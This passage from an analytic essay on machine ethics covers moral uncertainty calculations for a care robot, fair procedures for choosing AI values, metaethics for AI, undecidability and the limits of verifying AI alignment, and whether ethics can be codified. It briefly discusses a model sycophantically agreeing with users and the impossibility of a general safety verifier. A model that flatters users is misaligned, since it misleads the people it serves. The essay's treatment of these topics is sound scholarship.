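3. Score each action's choiceworthiness on each theory, meaning how strongly the theory counts for or against it.
4. For each action, multiply every score by the credence of its theory and add the results. Choose the action with the highest total.

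Suppose a patient refuses to take her tablet. Theory A puts her health first, and theory B puts her freedom first. Act X is to urge her again to take it, and act Y is to accept her refusal.

| Theory | Credence | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (health) | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| B (freedom) | 0.4 | −20 | 0 |

X scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = 6 − 8 = −2. Y scores 0, so the robot accepts the refusal, although it assigns theory A a higher probability of being correct.

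Suppose the designers halve every score on theory B. B still counts against X and ranks all the options in the same order, just as converting heights from feet to metres keeps their order. But X now scores 6 − 4 = 2, so the robot presses the patient. The robot will choose X if the designers multiply B's scores by anything below 0.75, and Y if the multiplier is above 0.75. Neither theory specifies how its units compare with the other's, so somebody has to supply a conversion rate.

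Bogosian recognises the problem and sorts theories into three kinds, which are those with scores that can be compared across theories, those with scores that can't, and those that only rank the options. For theories that are hard to compare, MacAskill has suggested treating them like voters. A related method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread, so that every theory has equal influence before weighting by credence. In the example, the standard deviation is 5 for A and 10 for B. X then scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, and the robot presses the patient. With only two options, this method always picks the one favoured by the theories with more combined credence, however serious the choice is according to the other theories.

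The result can also depend on options that the robot would never take. Suppose a third option, Z, is to leave without telling anyone about the refusal, and that it is worth −30 on theory A and −10 on theory B. The standard deviations become about 17.0 and 8.2. X now scores about −0.63, Z about −1.55 and Y still 0, so adding Z switches the robot's choice from X to Y, which is to accept the refusal.

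### Replies to the proposal

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises the maximising method because a very improbable theory can determine the decision if it assigns large enough values to the options. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.99 in a theory on which X is worth 10, and 0.01 in a theory on which X is worth −1,000. X scores 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, so the robot rejects it. The paper proposes other ways of combining theories that avoid this. But it is sometimes sensible to defer to improbable theories. Most people would want a machine to avoid an act that had a small chance of being an atrocity if the alternative involved little sacrifice.

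*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories instead of converting their scores to a common scale. In its running example, the best plan on a utilitarian theory is to steal insulin, while the best plan on an absolute moral theory is to wait. The machine follows whichever theory its users rank higher, and if they rank the two equally, it needs a further method to decide. The drawback is that even a tiny gain on the higher theory outweighs a disaster on the lower one, so a robot that ranked A above B would press the patient however badly that scored on B.

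Someone also has to supply the credences. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) represents a society's moral views as a small number of classes, each with its own moral preferences. A designer could set each credence to the size of a class, but this would measure how popular each view is. If 60 per cent of people favoured theory A, it would not follow that A had a 60 per cent chance of being correct.

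This raises the question of what the machine is uncertain about. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent that values eating cake at 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at 10 if he did not. The agent has a reason to study history, which would settle its uncertainty, and Yudkowsky holds that moral uncertainty must be resolvable in some way too. For a realist, moral facts would settle it. An anti-realist could have the robot estimate what people would accept after careful reflection, so the proposal does not strictly need realism. But a credence of 0.6 in theory A means very little if nothing would count as finding out that A was correct.

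Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, gives a different reason for uncertainty in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*. He thinks that people want several incompatible things, and that programming in a single objective may be dangerous in many high-stakes situations. Better evidence about which moral theory is true would not resolve this conflict, because it is between things people want.

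Robinson explains why it is hard to choose between these approaches. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a machine should treat their beliefs as evidence about the cinema. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact to find, and the machine should look for a compromise. Bogosian treats moral disagreement like the dispute about the cinema, while many AI researchers treat it like the choice between skiing and snorkelling. Robinson suspects that some of them do so because they assume there are no moral facts, but she argues that compromise could be right even if there are.

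### Fair procedures instead of moral truth

Gabriel thinks designers should stop trying to identify the true moral theory. He argues that even if someone found it, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. Designing machines to act under moral uncertainty, as Bogosian proposes, does not remove this problem, because people would also disagree about how much credence to give each theory. A nurse who gave theory B a credence of 0.9 would have no reason to accept a robot programmed with a credence of 0.4.

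He therefore asks how people who disagree could choose principles fairly, and discusses three answers from political philosophy.

One approach Gabriel discusses is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons, and human rights are his main example. A religious nurse and a utilitarian doctor could both agree that a robot must not assault a patient. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, and they don't determine which of the permitted actions the robot should take. Gabriel also discusses a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy. The reviewers found that these principles meant different things in different documents. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation.

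Another answer, from John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who did not know whether she would be the patient, the nurse or a taxpayer would probably want robots to be safe and open to human control. Gabriel suggests, more tentatively, that she might also want AI to benefit the worst off. Robinson objects that people can disagree about what anyone would choose behind the veil, and about how much a hypothetical choice should matter.

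The remaining answer is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar method, but this can fail to produce a stable result. Suppose three people rank what a robot should do after a refusal: wait, persuade, or call a doctor. The first prefers them in that order, the second prefers persuading, then calling, then waiting, and the third prefers calling, then waiting, then persuading. Two of the three prefer waiting to persuading, two prefer persuading to calling, and two prefer calling to waiting. Whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer something else. Robinson adds that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a vote might produce a "folk morality" as inaccurate as folk physics.

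Fair procedures also rest on moral assumptions. Gabriel starts from the belief that people are free and equal, and he says that some oppressive practices should be ruled out even where a society supports them. Someone who denied that people are equal would have no reason to accept what these procedures produce. The political approach has the advantage of requiring agreement on fewer moral claims, and people who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that everyone deserves a say.

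Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the public should make these decisions instead of experts. They think the best argument is that expert control would lead to illegitimate coercion, but that it works only if a machine's values can coerce its users, this coercion is illegitimate, a democratic procedure can justify it, and expert control cannot prevent the wrong. The argument is stronger for machines that act than for machines that only advise. A robot that locks a patient in her room until she takes her tablet clearly coerces her, but it is much less clear that a program coerces a nurse by giving her advice she can ignore.

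Two papers warn that a procedure for reaching agreement can hide disagreement. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a system should do more than produce a range of views. It should not simply agree when a user makes a contested moral claim, and if it later changes its answer, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or to please her. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which training leads a model to use calm, conciliatory language without saying whose interests must give way. Such a model might soothe a family arguing about whether their mother should continue treatment without helping them decide.

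### What if machines had ethics of their own?

Gabriel's procedures deal with disagreement among people. Lu considers what would happen if an AI system met his three conditions for having an ethics of its own, and so became another party to that disagreement. He divides the resulting metaethical questions into four domains, according to whose ethics someone examines and from whose perspective.

| | Human ethics | AI's own ethics |
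|---|---|---|
| Human perspective | Domain I: the traditional questions of metaethics | Domain II: for example, what an AI's moral statements mean |
| AI perspective | Domain III: for example, whether an AI would regard human moral talk as false | Domain IV: how an AI would understand its own moral thinking |

Lu argues that familiar metaethical theories do not carry over unchanged to new domains such as AI. Expressivists explain moral statements in terms of emotions or desires, which an AI might not have. Their opponents usually appeal to beliefs, which an AI might not have in the human sense. Mackie's error theory relies partly on the idea that people would need a strange faculty of intuition to detect moral properties, and Lu doubts that this idea fits a machine. He also thinks that what counts as a "natural" property differs between humans and AI. Relativists, as he describes them, excuse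 people from other cultures because anyone raised there might have reached the same verdict, but nobody can imagine being raised as a superintelligent machine. Realism also has a practical problem, because if such a machine were much better at finding moral facts, realists would seem to have reason to defer to it even when its goals threatened human beings.

Lu says these theories may need revision but does not claim to refute any of them. He calls Domain IV the most speculative of the four.

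Some of the theories need less revision than Lu suggests. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist whom Lu cites, explains moral judgement by the acceptance of norms rather than by feelings, and Lu describes moral intention as a plan-like commitment that an AI could have without any feelings. An expressivist could use such states to explain a machine's moral statements. If there are no objective moral properties, as error theory holds, a machine that attributes them to an act is as mistaken as a person who does, however either tried to detect them.

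The argument about natural properties is weaker still. A person can study a neural network's weights and a machine can study human hormones, so the two do not seem to need different ideas of nature. Relativists have also thought about minds unlike their own. In 1975, Gilbert Harman, another philosopher Lu cites, discussed visitors from space with no concern for human life and concluded that it would be odd to say they ought not to harm people. His conclusion is alarming if applied to AI, but it shows that relativism can cover such cases without anyone imagining a machine's upbringing.

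The scheme usefully separates questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether a chatbot treats human values as facts or as attitudes. This is a question about human ethics, and designers already face it when they build programs that give moral advice. Another is whether the chatbot has values of its own, and Lu's answer for current systems is no. But the columns of his table seem to imply that there are two ethics to study. A realist would say that humans and machines have two sets of beliefs about one subject, as they might about physics, and that if they disagreed about whether to respect a patient's refusal, at least one of them would be wrong.

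## What it means to say that ethics is computable, and what undecidability shows

A hospital may have settled which verdicts its care robot should aim at, either because it thinks they are true or because a fair procedure produced them. A machine may still be unable to reach those verdicts. Susan Leigh Anderson asked whether ethics is computable, and people who answer her may have any of four claims in mind.

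- Ethics is representable if people can write the morally relevant facts of a case, and the verdict on it, in symbols that a machine can process.
- Ethics is computable in the strict sense if some algorithm (a finite list of exact instructions) returns the right verdict in every case after finitely many steps.
- Ethics is discoverable if people can find that algorithm and have good reason to think it is the right one.
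- Ethics is feasible to compute if a machine can run the algorithm before it has to act.

An answer can be computable in the strict sense even if nobody knows what it is. One example is the question of whether it is ever right to lie to a dying patient. One program always prints "yes", and another always prints "no". If the question has a correct answer, one of these programs gives it, so the answer is computable, even though a hospital wouldn't know which program to use.

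The same is true of any finite list of cases. The Andersons' work on refusals of treatment involved 18 types of case. If each has one right verdict, either to accept the refusal or to challenge it, a table with 18 rows can store them all. There are 2^18 = 262,144 ways to fill in the table, and one of them is right in every row. An algorithm for these cases therefore exists, and the difficulty is finding it. Stenseke (2023) points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that a machine with a stored action for every input could act in constant time, though it would need a great deal of memory. The machine would also have to recognise each situation correctly, and the stored action would have to be appropriate every time that situation occurred.

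A table no longer works if the inputs can be of any length. A patient might explain her refusal in one sentence or in ten pages, and somebody can always add another relevant fact. There are then infinitely many possible cases, and whether any finite program can deal with all of them is a substantial question.

Some problems cannot be solved by any program. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, give a counting argument for this. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle number all programs, and likewise all inputs. Now define a yes-or-no problem whose correct answer on input 1 differs from program 1's output on that input, whose correct answer on input 2 differs from program 2's output, and so on. Every program gets at least one input wrong, so none solves the problem. There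 are so many more problems than programs that most problems have no algorithm.

This does not show that ethics is one of them, because most problems in this collection have answers that follow no pattern, whereas any plausible moral theory treats similar cases alike.

A real robot also has limited senses. A black-and-white camera with 100 × 100 pixels can produce 2^10,000 different images, or about 10^3,010. This number is finite, so a table with a verdict for each image exists mathematically, although nobody could build it. Results about what algorithms cannot do apply to an idealised machine with no limit on its inputs or memory. They are still relevant to robots, because designers want a method that keeps working however long a conversation gets.

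### An algorithm for utilitarianism

The Andersons' example of a computable ethical theory is hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure. They wrote a program that follows it. For each person an act would affect, the program takes the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (for example, on a scale from 2 to −2), its duration (for example, in days) and its probability. It then calculates:

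total net pleasure = sum of (intensity × duration × probability) over everyone affected

The right act is the one with the highest total.

Suppose a patient wants her grandson to visit after visiting hours. The robot can let him in (act A), which may disturb the patient in the next bed, or set up a telephone call instead (act B).

| Act | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
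| A (visit) | Patient | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| A (visit) | Patient in the next bed | −1 | 2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| B (call) | Patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The visit totals 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 and the call totals 1, so the robot lets the grandson in. If the probability that the patient enjoys the visit falls from 0.5 to 0.45, her product falls to 2.7 and the visit totals 0.9, so the robot should set up the call instead. The verdict changes at a probability of about 0.467.

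The theory's verdicts are clearly computable from these numbers, though neither this nor a machine's ability to follow the theory well would show that it is true. The Andersons think a machine might even follow it better than people do, since people tend to estimate instead of calculating, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook some of their options.

The Andersons treat getting the numbers as a separate problem, and point out that a human utilitarian would need them too. This is fair if the aim is to compare machines with people, but it leaves out most of the difficulty, because nobody can estimate a patient's enjoyment precisely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.45. Some of the inputs also require moral judgement. Someone has to decide whether the nurse who must stay late to let the grandson out is among the people affected, and whether her irritation counts as much as the patient's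 pleasure.

Whether a verdict is computable also depends on the machine's input. A machine given a number for each consequence only has to do arithmetic, but one given a description of the situation has to work out the consequences itself. There may be no algorithm for that, because the situation may include another computer program.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten until it reaches zero will stop, but one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero will run for ever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Running a program that stops shows that it stops, but a program that is still running after a million steps might stop at the next step or never.

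Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this problem. A version of the proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose there is a program H that solves it. Given the text of any program and any input, H always outputs the correct answer, either "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
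3. Now give D its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D runs for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so there can be no program that does what H was supposed to do.

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance of it correctly. Any program that attempts the halting problem, for example, will give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some inputs. Undecidability is a property of the whole set of instances, because any single instance can be answered correctly by some algorithm. For a particular program and input, either the program that always prints "stops" or the one that always prints "runs for ever" is correct.

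In 1953 Henry Rice proved a more general result about semantic properties of programs, meaning properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* gives an example of a structural property, having at most 100 internal states, which an algorithm can check.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could determine, for any robot's software, whether it would ever give an overdose. Take any program P, and write robot software that runs P, gives no medicine while P is running, and gives an overdose if P stops. The checker would then determine whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

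### Does undecidability rule out moral agency?

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) uses the halting problem to argue that machines that reason from learned moral principles cannot be moral agents. The argument can be set out like this:

1. These machines reason by computation, so the limits of Turing machines (Turing's mathematical model of a computer) apply to them.
2. A Turing machine cannot determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search for ever.
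3. The machine may therefore face a moral question on which it never reaches a verdict.
4. A moral agent must be able to reach a decision, as humans do.

The essay's example is a military drone whose target is using human shields. To always tell whether such a drone's reasoning would end, a "Moral Checking Machine" would have to solve the halting problem. The drone might therefore go on computing, whereas a human operator would decide one way or the other. The essay concedes that some moral decisions are computable.

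The premise about Turing machines is too strong. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it stops, but many programs obviously do. A program that scores five options by a fixed formula stops after the fifth, and a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations stops after the last one. For the argument to work, a decision about human shields would have to require a search with no limit. A morally hard decision does not necessarily require one, since a short calculation can settle a terrible choice, rightly or wrongly.

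Engineers could also give the drone a time limit, so that it holds fire if it has no verdict after two seconds. It would then always reach a decision. Holding fire might be the wrong decision, for example if the target was about to kill many people, but the human operator might also decide wrongly. The drone with a timer therefore meets the requirement that a moral agent always reach a decision, and a stricter requirement that it always decide correctly would rule out the operator as well.

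The argument also has little to do with learning, since it would apply equally to a program whose principles a philosopher had written, if that program could search without limit. And a moral agent can occasionally fail to decide, as when a nurse cannot make up her mind about reporting a friend's mistake.

### A right answer that no algorithm can always find

Englert and colleagues make a more careful argument using variations on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from one group of people to another. In their first case, children are on one track and workers on the other, and neither option is clearly right. In the next two, a bystander could shoot a villainess who seems about to divert the trolley towards the workers. In one, she is about to change her mind, and in the other, the switch has rusted and will not move. Shooting her would be wrong in both cases,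 but the bystander cannot know that.

Their last case removes these sources of uncertainty. The villainess, who claims to have reformed, has written the software for an automatic railway switch and hands over its source code. A robot must detain her until it has checked the code. If some sequence of signals would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, the robot should keep her in custody. Otherwise it should release her and let her install the switch. There is one right answer, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. Even so, no algorithm can give the right answer for every program she might have written.

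It might seem that only software that can run for ever would cause this problem, and a railway switch has to respond promptly. Englert and colleagues therefore add a promise that the software always finishes within c × n + c steps, where n is the length of the signal and c is a fixed number. The problem remains undecidable, because anyone who could solve it could also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
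2. Write switch software that responds to a signal of length n by simulating the first n steps of B on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, the software sends the train towards the workers. If not, it sends the train to the safe track.

The software always responds promptly, but it is dangerous for some signal if and only if B eventually stops on y. If B stops at step 1,000, the switch works correctly for every signal with fewer than 1,000 symbols and sends the train towards the workers for every longer one. A robot could test every signal of up to 999 symbols without finding anything wrong.

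If the robot went on testing longer and longer signals, it would eventually catch any dangerous program. But this testing could never clear a harmless one, so an innocent engineer would stay in custody forever. Given a deadline, the robot would sometimes have to guess.

The proof refutes the claim that a machine with complete information could always identify the better of two options. However, the example uses a very simple moral principle, which is to release the engineer if and only if her software is harmless. The difficulty is factual, because no algorithm can always determine whether software is harmless. A robot that only had to bet on whether the software was harmless would have the same trouble, and if someone told the robot the answer, it could reach its moral verdict in one step. The example therefore shows that a moral verdict can be undecidable because it depends on undecidable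 facts, but not that moral reasoning adds any undecidability of its own.

The example also allows the robot only two options. A sensible guard who could not verify the software would release the engineer and refuse to install it, or ask her for a simpler program. People usually judge an agent by what it could have worked out, and it would be unreasonable to blame a guard for failing to complete an infinite search, though someone might object that this changes the question, which was about what is best given all the facts.

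Englert and colleagues also describe a military version, in which drones inspect the software of suspicious vehicles and use deadly force only if it is malicious. They worry that a government could excuse a robot's war crime as a provably unavoidable exception. That would misuse the theorem, which shows that every checking program fails in at least one case, but not that it had to fail in this one. They acknowledge that failures might be rare, and that "most cases" is hard to define when there are infinitely many.

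### Undecidable logic and undecidable plans

A robot that reasons with explicit principles could store them as sentences in a formal logic and work out what follows from them. First-order logic is a natural choice, because it can express statements about all or some of the things in a domain and the relations between them, such as "every patient has a nurse who may overrule the robot". But Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is logically valid. So no algorithm can always tell whether an obligation follows from a set of principles. A robot can search systematically for a proof and will find one if the obligation follows, but if it doesn't, the search may never end.

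Designers can avoid this by using a less expressive language such as propositional logic, which only combines whole statements using words like "and", "or" and "not". An algorithm can check every combination of true and false, and three statements have eight combinations. On a ward with three patients, "the robot must respect every patient's refusal" becomes one statement about Ana, one about Ben and one about Carl. But designers have to rewrite the principle when a fourth patient arrives.

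Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has both decidable and undecidable versions. Many build on modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility and is decidable in its standard forms. But Stenseke reports that one fragment of "seeing to it that" logic, which researchers use to express what agents ought to bring about, is undecidable. He also describes a deontic logic that lets an algorithm compute permissions efficiently but can apply obligation and permission only to simple statements and their negations.

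Planning presents a similar choice. A care robot can hear a patient's answers but cannot directly observe how much pain she is in. Researchers represent such a problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes a hidden state with some probability and the robot receives imperfect evidence about that state. A plan specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that it is undecidable whether an adequate plan exists. If the robot can fully observe the state and its designers have listed all the states, algorithms can efficiently find good plans for many types of problem.

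The undecidability result for partial observation applies when the plan has no fixed end. Suppose instead that the robot makes only three decisions, each between two actions, and receives one of two possible observations after each action. A plan must specify 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices, so there are 2^7 = 128 plans, and an algorithm can compare them all. How quickly the number of plans grows with the number of decisions affects the problem's complexity, but not whether it is decidable.

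Another solution is to give less weight to the future. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1, and the robot gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before. Everything after the first hundred days can then add at most 0.9^100 × 10, or about 0.0003, to a plan's total. The robot can plan for only a hundred days and still come within that margin of the best possible result, although it may still be undecidable whether the best result exceeds some exact figure. But this method gives almost no weight to serious harm after the hundredth day. A utilitarian who thinks suffering matters equally whenever it happens could not accept this method.

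### Can an uncomputable standard be the right one?

Stenseke concludes from results about undecidability and running time that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is reasonable if a perfect machine is one that always finds the best option, in any environment and with limited resources. It doesn't show that the moral theories are false, because an act can be the best one available even if nobody could have calculated that it was. As Stenseke notes, many consequentialists, including Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not as a procedure for choosing them.

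In the preprint *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, Zenil (2018) goes further and argues that uncomputability is desirable in a global ethical framework. He discusses a proposal to base ethics on "logical depth", which measures how long it takes to produce an object from its shortest description. Random noise and simple repetition have little depth, while living things have a lot, so the proposal gives people a reason to preserve species. Logical depth is uncomputable, and Zenil thinks this leaves the framework open-ended, with no final goal that anyone could reach. He would use restricted, computable versions to guide everyday decisions.

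He acknowledges that such a framework could lead to inaction or waste. For example, mining Bitcoin increases logical depth by performing a great deal of computation, without any evident benefit. His case for uncomputability also conflates lacking a single goal with being uncomputable. "Increase logical depth as much as possible" is a single goal, even though no one can calculate how far anybody has achieved it, while Ross's list of duties has no single goal and does not need to be uncomputable. People who use a computable substitute for an uncomputable standard also need a reason to think the two usually agree, and they cannot always check this by computing the standard.

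### Are humans exempt?

Critics of machine ethics sometimes use undecidability to contrast machines with people. The contrast works only if human thinking can do something no algorithm can. If a computer could in principle simulate what happens in a nurse's brain, the halting problem limits her as well. Englert and colleagues avoid this dispute by making no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the engineer's software correctly.

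*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) seems to offer evidence of a human advantage. Under its formal definitions, for any accurate and trusted system of a certain kind, there are planning problems that humans can provably solve and the system cannot. In a simplified example, a program queries an AI system that never makes a false claim about whether the program itself will stop. If the system outputs "yes", the program runs for ever, and if it outputs "no" or declines to answer, the program stops. Either answer would be false, so the system has to decline, and the program then stops. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program stops and say so, but if the system output "yes", the program would run for ever.

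This advantage does not depend on being human, since a second AI system that trusted the first could reason in the same way. People also face similar puzzles. If a nurse is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", she will be wrong whether she says yes or no. If she stays silent, the correct answer is no, and anyone else in the room can say so. Each reasoner has questions that it cannot answer correctly but others can, so this gives no general reason to prefer a human judge.

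People may still be better than today's machines at noticing that a line of thought is going nowhere and trying something else. That would be a good practical reason to involve them, but it does not follow from the halting problem, because an algorithm can also give up and change its approach.

### Checking whether a machine will behave

Undecidability applies most clearly to verifying AI systems before they are used. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given standard of behaviour. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) points out that people often treat complete verification as an engineering problem that enough effort would solve, but Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for all programs. The paper also applies this result to automated content moderation,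 which is a less convincing example because a post is usually text, not a program, and the difficulty is in judging what it means.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the conclusion more strongly, claiming that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. The claim holds for a verifier that must work on every system, but many individual systems can be certified. Robot software whose only command is "wait" will never give an overdose, whatever the input, and a simple checker can prove it.

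More useful programs can also have guarantees. Suppose the last component of a medicine dispenser releases 10 milligrams whenever the rest of the software requests more than that. If no other component can release medicine, the dispenser never gives more than 10 milligrams at once, even if a neural network that nobody understands makes the requests. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* similarly argues that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards.

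Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers provide a specification of what their software should do, together with a proof that a computer can check. Checking a proof is decidable, because the computer only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. In the railway example, the engineer would be responsible for showing that her switch was safe.

The disadvantage is that, in any given formal system, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. If every safe switch program had a proof, the robot could search for one while testing longer and longer signals. One search or the other would always succeed, so the robot could decide every case, which is impossible. A regulator who insists on proofs will therefore reject some safe machines. That may be acceptable for a railway switch, since the manufacturer can usually write a simpler program.

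Real AI systems are also finite, while the theorems apply to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A language model that distinguishes 100,000 tokens and reads at most 1,000 of them at a time has about 10^5,000 possible inputs of full length. Whether it ever produces a forbidden output on one of them is decidable in principle, but nobody could check them all. An agent that can keep adding to its own files is closer to the idealised machine. For both kinds of system, developers would need proofs that exploit the system's structure, or would have to settle for evidence from tests.

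A proof also covers only what the specification states. "Never release more than 10 milligrams at once" is easy to write in a form that a computer can check. "Never override a competent patient's refusal" is much harder, because someone has to define competence and refusal precisely enough for a proof. If a definition is wrong, a system can be proved to follow the rule as written and still override a competent patient's refusal.

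## Whether ethics can be put into principles

A proof that a robot follows a rule is useful only if someone can write a suitable rule. Many machine ethicists assume that ethics is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of stated principles captures its verdicts, or at least its verdicts on the situations that machines will face. The Andersons concede that nobody has codified all of ethics yet, but regard this as unfinished work.

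Codifiability is a stronger claim than computability. A table with a row for each of 18 kinds of refusal makes the verdicts computable, but it is not a principle, because it does not explain why the verdict is "accept" for some kinds and "challenge" for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) makes a similar point about ethics as a whole. Most philosophers hold that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If so, true generalisations connect complete descriptions of the non-moral facts with moral verdicts. Philosophers on both sides of the debate refuse to call these generalisations principles, because they would contain many irrelevant facts and explain nothing.

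Some sentences look like principles but contain too little to guide a decision. *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* gives the example "murder is always wrong". If "murder" means wrongful killing, everyone can accept the sentence, but it doesn't help anyone decide which killings are wrong. Similarly, a robot with the rule "never put undue pressure on a patient" would still have to work out which pressure is undue.

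A principle can also serve as a standard, which explains why acts are right or wrong, or as a guide, which helps someone decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with two pieces of advice about shares. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success is, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor. The Andersons want one principle to do both jobs, since their machine must use it to choose an act and then cite it as a justification. People can find a guide useful even if applying it takes judgement. A nurse can follow the advice "be tactful", but a program that reasons only from stored definitions cannot follow it until someone defines tact.

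### Ethics as character

Virtue ethicists object that the field starts from the wrong question. They think the main question is what sort of person to be, and that what to do in a dilemma is secondary. The Andersons reply that machine ethics is concerned with machines' "actions rather than their metaphysical status", so it should use theories about actions.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that engineers must give a robot a noble character, since a patient mainly needs the robot to treat her well. But it does not address virtue ethics' claim about actions, which is that people need virtue to recognise the right act because no set of rules identifies it in every case. Aristotle wrote that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judgement about particular cases depends on perception. The philosopher John McDowell has built on these ideas.

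Suppose a patient refuses her pill on the evening after her husband's funeral. A good nurse might sit with her for ten minutes without mentioning it. On another evening the same silence would be neglect. The nurse can tell the difference, but she probably could not have written down in advance when to stay silent.

The Andersons could answer, correctly, that sitting in silence is also an action, so a principle could cover it. But that principle would also have to cover timing, tone and wording, as well as whether to accept or challenge a refusal. The rule "do what a kind nurse would do" does not help, because someone still has to work out what she would do. A machine might learn this from many examples of good nursing. That would avoid the objection, but only by doing without stated principles, so the Andersons would lose the justification they wanted.

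Some builders of ethical machines have considered virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such machines and includes virtue ethics among the types of theory it uses to classify them. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the machines independently and then discussed their disagreements. After several rounds, they still could not agree about four of the papers. Experts may therefore be unsure which theory a machine follows, even when it was built to be ethical.

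### Reasons that change with the context

Moral particularism is the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, bases his main argument on "holism" about reasons, the claim that a consideration that favours an act in one context may count against it, or not count at all, in another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it at a party, a reason not to make it at a funeral, and no reason either way somewhere else.

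Holists think that moral reasons behave in the same way. In an example from *Problems for Hard Moral Particularism*, someone promises to pick up a friend and then learns that the friend is planning a terrorist attack. The promise then stops being a reason to pick up the friend, rather than remaining a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one.

Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, can respond by adding exceptions to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A particularist will then look for an exception to the exception, such as when a man provokes an attack so that he can kill the attacker. The generalist can add another clause, and the exchange can continue.

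Holism alone does not show that the additions to a principle will never end. Reasons could depend on context in a regular way that a principle can describe, as in "a promise counts in favour of an act unless keeping it would help someone commit a serious crime". Particularists must also claim that no finite list of such conditions is complete. Richard Holton describes such a position, in which some principle explains each moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. If this position is correct, ethics cannot be codified. But a robot that only brings people their medicine on a ward does not need all of ethics, so a finite set of principles might be enough for it.

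Ross, whose theory the Andersons adopt, is on both sides of this debate. He was a generalist about prima facie duties, since he thought that gratitude, for example, always counts in favour of an act. But he saw no use in trying to formulate principles without exceptions about what someone ought to do overall. The Andersons take his list of duties but look for such a principle. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, think one is necessary because Ross tells people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, which lets them justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty to be the strongest. That danger is real and a principle would be useful, but this doesn't show that one exists.

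If radical particularism were true, machine ethics could not easily get around it by replacing stored principles with a neural network. The abstract of a talk at IPM, a research institute in Tehran, argues that the more radical versions of particularism are an obstacle to neural networks as well as to programs that manipulate symbols. This is plausible, because a network can judge a new case only if the case has something in common with those it was trained on. People also learn about right and wrong from a limited number of examples, so the same reasoning makes radical particularism hard to believe.

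### McLaren's ill-defined problems

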